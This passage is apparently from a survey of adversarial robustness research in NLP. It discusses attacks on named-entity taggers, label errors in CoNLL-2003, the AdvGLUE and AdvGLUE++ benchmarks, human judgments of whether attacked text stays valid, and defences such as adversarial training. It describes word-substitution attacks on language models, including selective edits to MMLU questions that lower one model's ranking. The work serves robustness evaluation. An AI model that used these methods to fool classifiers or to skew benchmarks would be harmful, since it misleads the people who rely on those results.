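Under the combined attack, the share of names that RoBERTa-CRF gave a wrong type rose from 4.5% to 14.3%, while the share it left untagged rose only from 7.1% to 10.8%. The largest increase in confusion was between political places, such as cities and countries, and other places, such as mountains and lakes. CoNLL-2003 has a single type for all of these, so confusing them would not lower a model's score on that dataset.

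Lin and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa-CRF more robust by adding altered sentences to its training data. Replacing the letters of each name with random ones worked best, raising F1 on new names from 63.4 to 66.3. Swapping names between training sentences raised it only to 64.7, and joining the first half of one sentence to the second half of another lowered it to 61.1.

### Replacing the words around the names

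Chen, Neves and Solorio ran their attack on CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes and W-NUT17, a collection of social media posts. It leaves the names alone and changes the context words that should reveal most about them. They compared five ways of choosing these words:

- at random
- by part of speech, taking nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs
- by grammar, taking words that a parser connects to the name
- by phrase, taking words from noun phrases near the name
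- by gradient, taking words that interact most strongly with the name inside a BERT model

The attack then replaced each chosen word with a WordNet synonym or with a word RoBERTa predicted for that position. With five words changed per sentence, the F1 of a fine-tuned BERT fell by about 10 to 20 points. RoBERTa's predictions lowered the score much more than synonyms did, but preserved slightly less of the meaning.

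Random choice and the gradient were the two most effective methods, so the result only weakly supports the idea behind the attack, that some context words matter much more than others. However, random choice changed the text's meaning more, which may explain part of its success. Five words is also a lot to change in this dataset, because the average sentence in the CoNLL-2003 test set has only about 13 words, including the names. No human checked the entity types after the change, so some of the lost points may come from cases like "Wilson guidance".

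The social media posts were less affected. Chen, Neves and Solorio suggest this is because a tagger trained on short, badly spelled texts can't rely much on context.

### Both kinds of change on CoNLL-2003

Srinivasan and Vajjala tested both kinds of change on CoNLL-2003 with three publicly available taggers, one of which, TNER, is a fine-tuned transformer. They did not choose names or sentences for their difficulty. The table shows the taggers' F1 scores.

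| Change | TNER | Stanza | Flair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Names shuffled within the test set | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Generated names for people and places | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Up to three context words replaced | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Names shuffled and context words replaced | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Whole sentence paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Shuffling exchanges names of the same type between sentences, so "spokesman Bala Naidoo told Reuters" became "spokesman Deborah Compagnoni told Watford". This lowered scores by three or four points. Substituting generated names from the United States, Canada and India lowered them by six or seven, as did replacing context words.

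Paraphrasing lowered the scores most, but those scores cover only the 399 sentences that were kept after tag matching, while the score for unaltered text covers the full test set. Part of the difference could come from the choice of sentences, because there is no score for the same 399 sentences before paraphrasing.

The replaced context words also include small words and punctuation marks. In one altered sentence, "suspect that these killings" became "suspect the these killings". The paper accepts some noise because the original data also contain errors, but a tagger's failure on an ungrammatical sentence doesn't necessarily show that it uses context poorly.

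Srinivasan and Vajjala found that under the combined change, TNER's F1 fell by 9% when both the type and the boundaries had to match, but by only 3% when only the boundaries counted. In most of the errors, TNER still found the name but gave it the wrong type. Organisations were affected most.

Altered German and Hindi data gave similar results, with the largest losses when both names and context changed. Scores for a fine-tuned multilingual BERT fell from 0.83 to 0.75 on the German half of CoNLL-2003, and scores on a Hindi dataset fell from 0.62 to 0.48. On W-NUT17, however, TNER scored higher on three of the five altered sets than on the original text. Shuffling the names, for example, raised its F1 from 0.60 to 0.63. Some of the original names in the W-NUT17 posts may have been harder to recognize than their replacements.

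The researchers trained on 60% of the sentences with both changes and tested on the other 40%. The training raised F1 on the altered English sentences from 0.82 to 0.87, with almost no loss on the original test set. For German, training from scratch with such sentences raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.85 on the altered text and from 0.83 to 0.89 on the original.

These gains probably overstate how much the training would help on new text. The added sentences were altered versions of test sentences, and the shuffled names all came from the test set. The retraining data therefore contained many of the names and much of the wording later used to test the taggers.

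### Memorised names or use of context

Lin and colleagues conclude that taggers tend to memorise patterns in names and make too little use of context. Their taggers coped far better with new words around a name than with a new name in the same sentence. The researchers reason that a tagger that relied on context would show the opposite pattern.

The comparison is uneven, though, because they replaced every name and only up to three context words per sentence, and they chose new names that were hard to recognise. Srinivasan and Vajjala shuffled the names in CoNLL-2003 without selecting hard ones, and this did less harm than changing up to three context words. The two experiments also used different datasets, so the choice of names may not explain the whole difference, but it probably caused a large part of the 29-point loss.

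The selection also gives some evidence that taggers do use context. Except for people's names, which Lin and colleagues generated separately, the taggers had failed on every new name when given it alone. If RoBERTa-CRF labelled some of these names correctly inside a sentence, the surrounding words must have helped. Its F1 of 63.4 combines all entity types, including people's names, so the size of this effect is unknown.

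Rueda and colleagues compared how well taggers find names that occur in CoNLL-2003's training data and names that don't, without altering any text. On the original test set, three strong taggers found 96% to 97% of the names that occur in the training data and about 92% of the others. A tagger that had only memorized its training names would have found almost none of the others. But models such as RoBERTa are pretrained on a great deal of other text, which may include names that are missing from CoNLL-2003's training data.

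A familiar name in an unusual role is a harder test. One article in the test set mentions a company called Manitoba Pork and later refers to it as just "Manitoba", in a line about hog prices. All three taggers labelled the shortened name as a location. A tagger needs the earlier mention to get this right, and "Manitoba" usually refers to a place. Together, these results suggest that taggers use both a name and its context, but that a strong association with the name can outweigh weak evidence from the context.

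### Errors in the labels

An article in the CoNLL-2003 test set reports that "William Hill" is taking bets on a football match. William Hill is a British bookmaker, but the dataset labels it as a person, so a tagger that correctly answers "organisation" loses points. In *CLEANCONLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) corrected this and many other labels in the training, development and test sets.

They started from an earlier corrected version of the dataset and used an existing resource to link many of its names to Wikipedia pages. The linked page often determines the name's type. For example, if "CHINA" links to the page for China's football team, which Wikidata classes as a national sports team, the software labels the name an organisation. Two people chose the type for pages that the rules could not classify.

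They then looked for remaining inconsistencies by cross-checking. They divided the distinct names into 20 groups and, for each group, trained a tagger on only the sentences that contained none of that group's names. The tagger could not have memorised labels for those names from the training sentences, so a person inspected each case where its prediction differed from the current label. The first round flagged 1,020 names and led to 521 corrections.

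CleanCoNLL changed 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set. The best F1 among four taggers rose from 93.9 on the original data to 97.1 on the corrected data. Rücker and Akbik also examined 100 apparent errors on each version, all made by the same kind of tagger. On the original, 47 were correct predictions counted as errors because the labels were wrong (95% Wilson interval about 38% to 57%), compared with 6 on CleanCoNLL (about 3% to 12%).

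The researchers did the annotation and the later checking themselves, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Some of the changes are choices of convention. For example, CleanCoNLL labels national teams as organisations throughout, although the original guidelines classify them as locations.

These errors limit how precisely any attack on CoNLL-2003 can measure robustness. A tagger with an F1 of 93.9 is about six points short of a perfect score. If wrong labels cause nearly half of that gap, they account for about three points, roughly as much as taggers lost when Srinivasan and Vajjala shuffled the names.

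Label errors that an attack left unchanged would partly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but an attack on names moves these errors around. For example, "William Hill" is wrongly labeled PER in a betting notice, where it refers to a company. If shuffling moves the name and its label into a sentence about a spokesman, the label becomes correct. The person's name that replaces it in the notice then appears where a reader would expect a company.

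Two of the errors that Srinivasan and Vajjala present depend on these disputed labels. In one, they replaced "Syria" with "Timor-Leste" in a football report, and the tagger's output changed from location to organisation, which is correct under CleanCoNLL's convention. In the other, changing the full stop after the cricket team Victoria to a colon changed the output from organisation to location. The original data label Victoria as an organisation but Tasmania, its opponent in the same match, as a location. A tagger trained on such labels has little basis for choosing between the two types, and a change of punctuation may be enough to alter its output.

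### CoNLL# and the two CoNLL++ test sets

Rueda and colleagues made another corrected test set, CoNLL#, by comparing three earlier corrections and resolving their disagreements. Unlike CleanCoNLL, it follows the original guidelines as closely as possible and leaves the training data unchanged, so that the test and training labels use the same conventions. It therefore still labels national teams as locations.

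They changed 457 labels and also corrected how the text was split into sentences and words. One sentence ended after "Results of National Basketball" and the next began with "Association games on Friday", so no tagger could label the National Basketball Association as one name. The headline had a faulty break in 43 of the 59 sports reports that consist only of data.

Three taggers trained on the original data gained more than two points on CoNLL#. The best of them, LUKE, rose from 94.4 to 97.1, the same score as the best tagger on CleanCoNLL. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two test sets disagree on about 620 word tags, or a little over 1%. Boundary errors made up 39% of the remaining errors, more than any other kind. Taggers still did worst on economic news, which is full of abbreviations and obscure companies. LUKE scored 92.7 there, compared with 98.3 on sport.

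Two other test sets are both called CoNLL++, so a score "on CoNLL++" can refer to either. Wang and colleagues' 2019 set keeps the original test articles from 1996 and corrects 309 labels. Liu and Ritter's 2022 set uses new articles from 2020. A high score on the 2019 set may show that a tagger agrees with the corrected labels, while a high score on the 2022 set shows that it works on more recent news.

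### News from 2020

Liu and Ritter tested whether taggers trained on 1996 news still work on recent text. They collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020, exactly 24 years after most of the original test articles, and matched the original test set's total word count. To check that their labelling followed the original style, they also relabelled old test articles mixed in with the new ones. Their labels on the old articles agreed with the originals at an F1 of 95.5.

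They then trained more than 20 taggers on the original CoNLL-2003 training data and tested them on both sets. Each score in the table is the average of five training runs.

| Tagger | 1996 news | 2020 news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 72.6 | −18.4 |
| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF | 90.3 | 84.4 | −5.9 |
| ELMo | 92.4 | 87.1 | −5.3 |
| Flair | 92.5 | 87.3 | −5.2 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 89.9 | −1.8 |
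| RoBERTa-large | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6 |
| T5-3B | 92.6 | 93.2 | +0.6 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.0 |

The newer models did no worse on ordinary news from 24 years later, although both the names and the stories had changed. Unlike the names in RockNER, these new names were not chosen for being hard to tag. However, RoBERTa and T5 were trained on web text collected as late as 2019, which must have included many people and companies that were in the news in 2020.

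One of two possible causes of the older models' losses is overfitting to the test set. Researchers had been comparing taggers on it for almost 20 years, so they might have favoured designs that happened to suit it. Liu and Ritter found two pieces of evidence against this explanation.

Each extra F1 point on the 1996 test set went with about 2.7 extra points on the 2020 set. If the designs had suited only the old test set, each gain there would have brought a smaller gain on new text. The researchers also randomly redivided the original articles into training, development and test sets. Most taggers scored slightly higher on the redivided test set, whereas overfitted ones should have scored lower. The researchers tried only one such division, which may have produced an easier test set than average.

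They attribute most of the losses to the passage of time, and in particular to the age of the text a model was pretrained on. Flair and ELMo had been pretrained on news from 2007 to 2011. When the researchers pretrained them again on news from 2016 to 2019, ELMo's F1 on the 2020 set rose from 87.1 to 90.8 and Flair's from 87.3 to 88.5. Flair also lost 1.6 points on the 1996 set, so more than half of the narrowing of the gap between its two scores came from doing worse on old news.

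The evidence for RoBERTa is weaker. Models further trained on news from a single year between 2007 and 2019 had F1 scores between 92.7 and 93.3 on the 2020 set. Scores tended to be higher for later training years, but the increase was uneven, and the differences were about as large as those between training runs.

The age of the training text can't explain all the differences between models either. BiLSTM-CRF and BiLSTM-CNN-CRF used the same kind of word vectors, trained on Wikipedia text up to 2014, yet one lost 18 points and the other six. Larger models of the same design also tended to lose less. The experiments show that overfitting is an unlikely explanation and that older training text does some harm, but a model's design and size seem to matter at least as much as the age of its training text.

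### LLMs that write out the names

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained eight open LLMs with three to nine billion parameters on CoNLL-2003 and compared different answer formats. The table gives the average F1 of the eight models.

| Form of the answer | F1 |
|---|---|
| The sentence with names in brackets | 93.6 |
| The sentence with names between XML tags | 93.4 |
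| A list of names, each numbered by occurrence | 93.3 |
| Lists of names grouped by type | 92.6 |
| A list of names with character positions | 61.6 |

The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 93.9 with brackets, slightly above the best encoder in the comparison, but only 63.2 with character positions. It may still have recognised the names in the second format, which also required it to count the characters before each one. An attack on an LLM tagger could cause a similar loss by disrupting the format of its answer, so researchers should check format errors separately from wrong types and boundaries.

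CoNLL-2003 has been public for over 20 years, and LLMs may have memorised its labels. Zhan and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they gave the LLMs five worked examples in the prompt instead of training them. The scores were far lower than after training, on both the original data and CleanCoNLL. A model that could recall the labels should have done better, so this is some evidence against memorisation of the whole dataset.

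Second, Zhan and colleagues replaced the label names with symbols and retrained the LLMs. ORG became A, PER became B, LOC became C and MISC became D. In "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend", a model had to mark Havel and Albright with B and Czech with D. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points on either dataset, whether or not the prompt explained the symbols. They conclude that LLMs do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels.

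The result does not rule out such memorisation. The LLMs were trained on thousands of sentences with the new symbols, so they could learn that B means person. A model that had already memorised Havel as a person could then output B instead of PER and keep its score. The experiment shows that the LLMs did not depend on the words used as labels, but a test for memorised names would have to change the names or the context. CleanCoNLL is not a fully independent check either, since it uses the same articles and keeps 91.5% of the original labels.

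LLMs and encoders make different types of errors. Zhan and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with BERT-MRC, a tagger based on BERT. Missed names made up 45.5% of BERT-MRC's errors but only 13.7% of Llama's. Llama more often gave a name the wrong type (38.2% of its errors) or tagged something that the dataset doesn't count as a name (25.2%).

Some of those errors may come from the dataset. In a sentence about a rugby player, Llama labelled the "Super 12" competition as miscellaneous, but it is untagged in the original data. Rücker and Akbik report that CleanCoNLL labels sports leagues more consistently as miscellaneous, so Llama's answer may well be correct.

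## AdvGLUE and whether attacked sentences keep their labels

For many of the attacks in the earlier sections, any change in the model's answer counts as a success, and no one checks whether the original label is still correct. To build the AdvGLUE benchmark, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, automatically discarded most of the results and had crowdworkers label many of the rest to check whether the original labels were still correct.

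### Five tasks and fourteen attacks

Two of the tasks are SST-2 and MNLI. The other three also use short texts:

- QNLI pairs a question from SQuAD with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer.
- RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is a small inference dataset drawn from news and Wikipedia, with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.
- QQP (Quora Question Pairs) asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same.

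One QNLI question is about the population of the Dutch Republic before an emigration. The sentence paired with it breaks off after "amounted to ca.", just before the figure, so the correct label is that it does not contain the answer. In a clearly valid adversarial example, TextBugger put a space inside the word "huge", and the attacked models then predicted that the sentence does contain the answer.

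The attacks started from GLUE's public development sets. Five of the methods change words: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO (takes substitutes from a database of word meanings) and CompAttack (combines the other approaches). Another five work on whole sentences. Three of them rewrite the sentence, and two add a distraction, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The remaining four sources are tests that people wrote or designed templates for, including Adversarial NLI and the false sentences from AddSent. Wang and colleagues paired each AddSent sentence with its question to make a QNLI example labelled "not answered".

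### Three filters

The software-generated word changes and rewrites went through three filters.

1. Transfer. The software attacked a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models. An example stayed only if it fooled all three.
2. Fidelity. The researchers discarded any word-level example with more than 15% of its words changed. Among the rewritten sentences, they kept those that software rated closest in meaning to the originals.
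3. Human labels. Crowdworkers first practised on 20 unaltered items and had to get at least 85% right. Five of those who qualified then labelled each example, which stayed if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original.

The final test set has 4,978 items. Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to about 35% of them, the distractions and the human-written items, because they considered those items valid by definition or already checked. That assumption is a little optimistic for the distractions, since annotators had disputed some labels in Naik and colleagues' stress tests.

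### How many examples people rejected

According to the abstract of the AdvGLUE paper, around 90% of generated examples change the meaning or mislead people, but the detailed figures don't support this. Of every 100 successful word-level attacks on SST-2, 62 failed the transfer filter, 16 changed too many words, 12 failed the human check and 10 survived. On MNLI the numbers were 41, 39, 14 and 6. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can be valid, so the transfer filter removed many examples for reasons unrelated to their labels.

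A better measure is the share of examples that people rejected out of those they were shown. The table gives this share for the word-level attacks, calculated from the paper's filter rates.

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 22% | 35% | 54% | 26% | 45% |
| CompAttack | 50% | 83% | 71% | 59% | 74% |
| BERT-Attack | 52% | 80% | 76% | 68% | 83% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 78% | 75% | 57% | 71% |
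| SememePSO | 65% | 77% | 72% | 67% | 71% |

People rejected TextBugger's misspellings least often on every task. All five attacks did worse on MNLI than on SST-2, as expected if small changes in meaning matter more in inference. For the sentence rewrites, the paper gives only the combined share removed by all three filters, which was 89% to 97% for the two methods that often succeeded.

These rejection rates probably overstate how often the attacks produce invalid text. If an edit changes the correct label, every accurate model will stop predicting the old label, and the edit will pass the transfer filter. The filter therefore passes a larger share of invalid examples than of valid ones. The human check is also strict. Even on unaltered items, the qualified workers' majority vote matched the dataset's label for only 95 of 100 SST-2 sentences and 85 of 100 MNLI pairs, so at least 15% of ordinary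 MNLI pairs would probably have failed the check.

The check did not catch everything. In one QQP pair printed in the paper as an example, the first question was originally whether someone can learn mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26, and the second was whether they can at 24. The rewriting software changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean the same thing, but the label is still "not equivalent", so a model that correctly answers "equivalent" is marked wrong.

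### What the models of 2021 scored

The table gives the original scores in per cent for the large versions of six models, each fine-tuned on the ordinary GLUE training data. The averages cover all five tasks.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | SST-2 | MNLI, matched | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 58.6 | 14.6 | 57.5 | 23.0 |
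| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 52.5 | 45.4 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 51.8 | 63.8 | 73.0 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 79.0 |

The models lost between 32 and 52 points. Human-written items were the hardest on the whole. DeBERTa, for example, got 63% to 75% of the word-level items right but only 23% of those from Adversarial NLI.

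BERT and RoBERTa were at a disadvantage because the software selected most of the items for fooling models of those two types. Wang and colleagues respond that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa even though the attacks did not target it. But ELECTRA did about as well as RoBERTa or better on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, and its low average comes from MNLI and RTE. Its 23% on RTE is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have a systematic weakness there, but a mix-up in the order of the labels would produce similar scores.

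### Asking people about attacked text

The AdvGLUE workers chose a label for each text, while Morris and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. For each attack and dataset they studied, they took 100 successful examples, showed the original and altered texts side by side, and collected ten ratings per example, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

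Jin and colleagues had reported a much better result for TextFooler. Their judges rated each altered text as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the average scores were 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. Morris and colleagues attribute such differences largely to the wording of the question, since people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when their meanings differ.

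Under the stricter limits described in the introduction, TextFooler's success rate on MR fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Morris and colleagues removed the limits one at a time to find out which mattered most. The success rate rose to 52.9% without the stricter word-similarity limit, 28.7% without the sentence-similarity limit, and 11.6% without the grammar checker. Most of the original attack's success had therefore depended on loose substitutes for single words, and hardly any on bad grammar.

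In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-substitution attacks against classifiers trained on film and business reviews. They asked 378 adults about more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order. For each text, participants chose a positive or negative label, rated the grammar and clarity, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

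| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

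The three attacks that take their substitutes from a masked language model (BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack) are among the four with the lowest label agreement. This fits the earlier observation that a word can suit its context and still reverse the opinion a sentence expresses. For BAE and CLARE, readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

Changing more words made a text more suspicious but did not affect how often readers chose the original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors don't make readers suspicious, but their figures may show the opposite. Readers answered a question about whether the text followed the rules of grammar. They suspected a computer in 44.6% of the cases in the "yes" column and 73.0% of those in the "no" column. If the columns refer to the grammar question, readers were more suspicious of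 texts they considered ungrammatical.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give a much harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people judge individual word swaps, used a probability calculation to combine the answers, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. This standard is strict because one bad swap makes the whole text fail. If a text has four swaps and each independently has a 50% chance of being acceptable, only one text in 16 passes. A review can fail this test and still be obviously positive, so the estimate does not contradict the 71.9% label agreement.

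### From a 90% success rate to a valid one

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right, and an attack turns 810 of those wrong, for a success rate of 90%. If 72% of the 810 altered texts are valid, about 583 of the model's new answers are real errors:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successful examples that are valid

0.90 × 0.72 ≈ 0.65

Accuracy under attack, counting only valid examples, rises from 9% to about 32%.

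The multiplication is correct if the attack submits one text per item and the valid share was measured on successful examples from the same attack, model type and dataset. A share measured on all altered texts would probably be too high, because texts whose correct label has changed seem more likely to change the model's answer.

Label agreement also differs slightly from the share of texts that are valid. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues chose the stated label for only 88.8% of unaltered texts, and with two labels, guessing would be right half the time. If readers guess on every invalid text, 71.9% agreement means that about 56% of the texts are valid, and the success rate falls to 51%. If they never choose the original label for an invalid text, 81% are valid and the success rate is 73%.

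An attack's measured success rate also depends on which examples count as valid. TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of MR reviews, and readers kept the original label for 85.9% of its examples. Counting only those would lower the success rate to about 74%. When Morris and colleagues set strict limits on how much the meaning could change, the measured rate was 10.6%.

Even with the correct share, the product measures only the examples that the attack returned. An attacker who discarded each invalid text and kept searching might find a valid one for the same review. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that more searching would not always help much. Under their strict limits, TextFooler averaged 27 queries per MR review and had a success rate of 10.6%, while the genetic algorithm averaged 4,432 queries and had a success rate of 12.0%.

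### When a defender doesn't need valid text

Validity may seem irrelevant to someone who runs a spam filter, because a spammer succeeds if a message gets through and still sells something, however odd its wording. Morris and colleagues give the similar case of an illegally shared document, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues agree that the right criteria depend on the situation, but they point out that spam, phishing and fake news have to convince a human reader. Text that looks computer-made may get past the filter but fail to convince that reader.

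This argument supports the claim that an attacker can evade a particular filter with a particular method, because clumsy grammar and a changed meaning are acceptable as long as the message still achieves the attacker's goal. It also supports the narrower claim that small edits make a classifier's output unstable.

This argument does not help when the correct label has changed. If an attack removes the sales pitch from a message, a filter that lets it through has made no mistake. The argument also doesn't support claims that a model misunderstands text that people understand, or rankings of models by accuracy under attack. A model that correctly follows a change in meaning would lose points in such a ranking.

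### LLMs on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++

*DecodingTrust* (2023) reports AdvGLUE results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given the tasks in a prompt without being trained on them. It also introduces AdvGLUE++, built by running five automated word-level attacks against three open LLMs, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The table gives average accuracy with the simplest prompt. The figures for unaltered text are averages of the paper's task scores.

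| Test set | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GLUE items | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 55.6% | 49.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 63.3% | 59.7% |

GPT-4 was well ahead of the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard at the time, which scored 65.8%. It lost 17 points on SST-2 but none on QQP. It also got all 57 AddSent items right, while BERT got six in 2021. But all 57 are labelled "not answered", so a model that always gave that answer would also get them all right. Warning the models in the prompt that someone might have altered the text made no significant difference.

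GPT-4's score fell about three times as much on AdvGLUE++ as on AdvGLUE. Wrong labels may explain some of the difference. On the QQP question pairs made to fool Alpaca, GPT-4 scored 23% and GPT-3.5 scored 25%, where guessing would give about 50%. Both models are stronger than Alpaca but may share a weakness with it, or the attack may have changed whether the paired questions mean the same thing. Human labels for those pairs would show which explanation is right.

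*Robustness Over Time* (2023) compares successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on AdvGLUE, with adversarial text in the question, the task description or the worked examples. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to test whether compressing an LLM makes it less robust. The leading models of 2026 seem to have no public AdvGLUE scores.

### Why a fixed set is easier than a fresh attack

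A high AdvGLUE score from a new model would be weak evidence that the model resists attacks. The software searched through many versions of each sentence for one that BERT and RoBERTa got wrong. A new model is tested only on that version, which was not chosen to exploit the new model's weaknesses.

Suppose each sentence has 50 possible altered versions, and a new model has an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong. On a fixed set with one version per sentence, the model gets 5% of the sentences wrong. An attack that can try all 50 versions on the model succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real errors are not independent, so the gap would usually be smaller, but the same model can look robust on the fixed set and fragile under the attack.

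The drop from AdvGLUE to AdvGLUE++ fits this explanation, since Alpaca and Vicuna resemble GPT-4 more closely than BERT does. But AdvGLUE++ is still a fixed set of sentences that were not adapted to GPT-4. An attack that queried GPT-4 directly could have found more errors, though someone would have needed to check that the attacked sentences kept their labels.

### Lowering one model's score more than others'

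If altered questions exploit the weaknesses of particular models, someone could use them to distort a leaderboard. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tested this on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They attacked one of three small open LLMs at a time, using BAE or a misspelling attack, and measured how the scores of all three changed.

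Aiming BAE at Qwen2-7B lowered its accuracy from 74% to 52%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69% to 60% and Mistral-7B from 59% to 51%, so Qwen2-7B dropped from first place to second. The researchers then added a rule that accepted an edit only if the target model got the question wrong and the other models got it right. BAE then lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%. In another test, Qwen2-7B fell from 74% to 58% and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%, which put the smaller model ahead by about 11 questions.

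The experiment supports the basic claim that altered questions can change the ranking of small models. Some of the selectivity is by design, because the edits were selected using the same models' answers. Several of the largest effects are also unreliable. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's apparent fall from 69% to 32% comes from comparing its score on all 285 questions with its score on college chemistry questions alone. Selectively raising one model's score was harder. Paraphrases chosen to help Qwen2.5-7B raised its score from 81% to 86%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 16 points.

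Dubrovsky and colleagues describe the edits as preserving meaning but report no human check. BAE was one of the two attacks with the lowest label agreement in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Changing one word in an exam question can also easily change the correct option. The selective rule gives some protection because it requires the other models to still choose the original answer. However, if those models memorised the question during training, they may choose that answer even when the edit has made it wrong.

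## How defences are compared on these datasets

Most of the models in the earlier sections had no protection against attacks. Goyal and colleagues sort the many proposed defences into three groups: adversarial training, methods that detect or correct altered words, and certification, which proves that certain changes cannot alter a prediction.

The simplest form of adversarial training adds an attack's successful examples to the training data, as Jia and Liang did with AddSent. But finding these examples takes many model queries per text, and the search would have to be repeated whenever the model changed. Several faster methods therefore search for harmful changes to the word vectors instead of the words.

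### Small changes to word vectors

The numbers in a word vector can change by any small amount, and the gradient shows which small change would do the most harm. Training then teaches the model to give the correct answer despite that change. For a text with word vectors x and correct label y, let L be the model's loss, θ its parameters and r the change. Training looks for the θ that minimises

average over the training texts of max L(x + r, y; θ), where r is no longer than ε

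The maximum stands for the attack, and ε limits its size. The quickest approximation takes one step along the gradient g of the loss:

r = ε × g / length of g

If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ε = 0.1 the change is (0.06, 0.08).

PGD (projected gradient descent) takes several smaller steps and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the limit ε. FreeLB also enlarges each training batch with copies altered in different ways, and TAVAT adapts the search to individual words. The weakness of all three is that the altered vectors rarely correspond to real words. The model therefore trains on inputs that nobody could type, while a real synonym may lie much further away than ε.

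### Mixtures of synonyms

Other methods limit the search to mixtures of a word and its synonyms. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, replace each word's vector with a weighted average:

v = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x₁ to xₘ are the vectors of the word and its synonyms, and the weights β are non-negative and add up to 1. A mixture might be 70% "film", 20% "movie" and 10% "picture". All mixtures of three words form a triangle with the words at its corners. For any number of words, the region is called a convex hull.

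The method, DNE, draws the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution. A setting of the distribution controls whether each mixture stays close to a single word, as in a real substitution, or blends the words more evenly. DNE also uses the gradient to find the mixtures that cause the largest errors, and trains the model on those.

When DNE classifies a text, it makes several random mixtures and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. If an attacker has already replaced "film" with "movie", these mixtures come from the synonyms of "movie", some of which may not be synonyms of "film". Training therefore includes synonyms of synonyms, at a lower weight.

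ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) also trains on points inside the convex hull. Both methods need a list of synonyms in advance. DNE's list contains up to eight near neighbours of each word in a vector space adjusted to bring synonyms together, so an attacker with a different dictionary can choose a word training never covered.

### Softer labels and higher temperatures

A different group of defences changes how confident the model becomes. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 100%. Label smoothing sets a lower target. With K labels and a smoothing value s,

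target for the correct label = 1 − s + s/K

target for each other label = s/K

With two labels and s = 0.1, the targets are 95% and 5%. A related method, Flooding-X, keeps the training loss from falling much below a chosen level.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, propose training at a higher temperature. A classifier calculates a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. If l(c) is the score for label c and T is the temperature,

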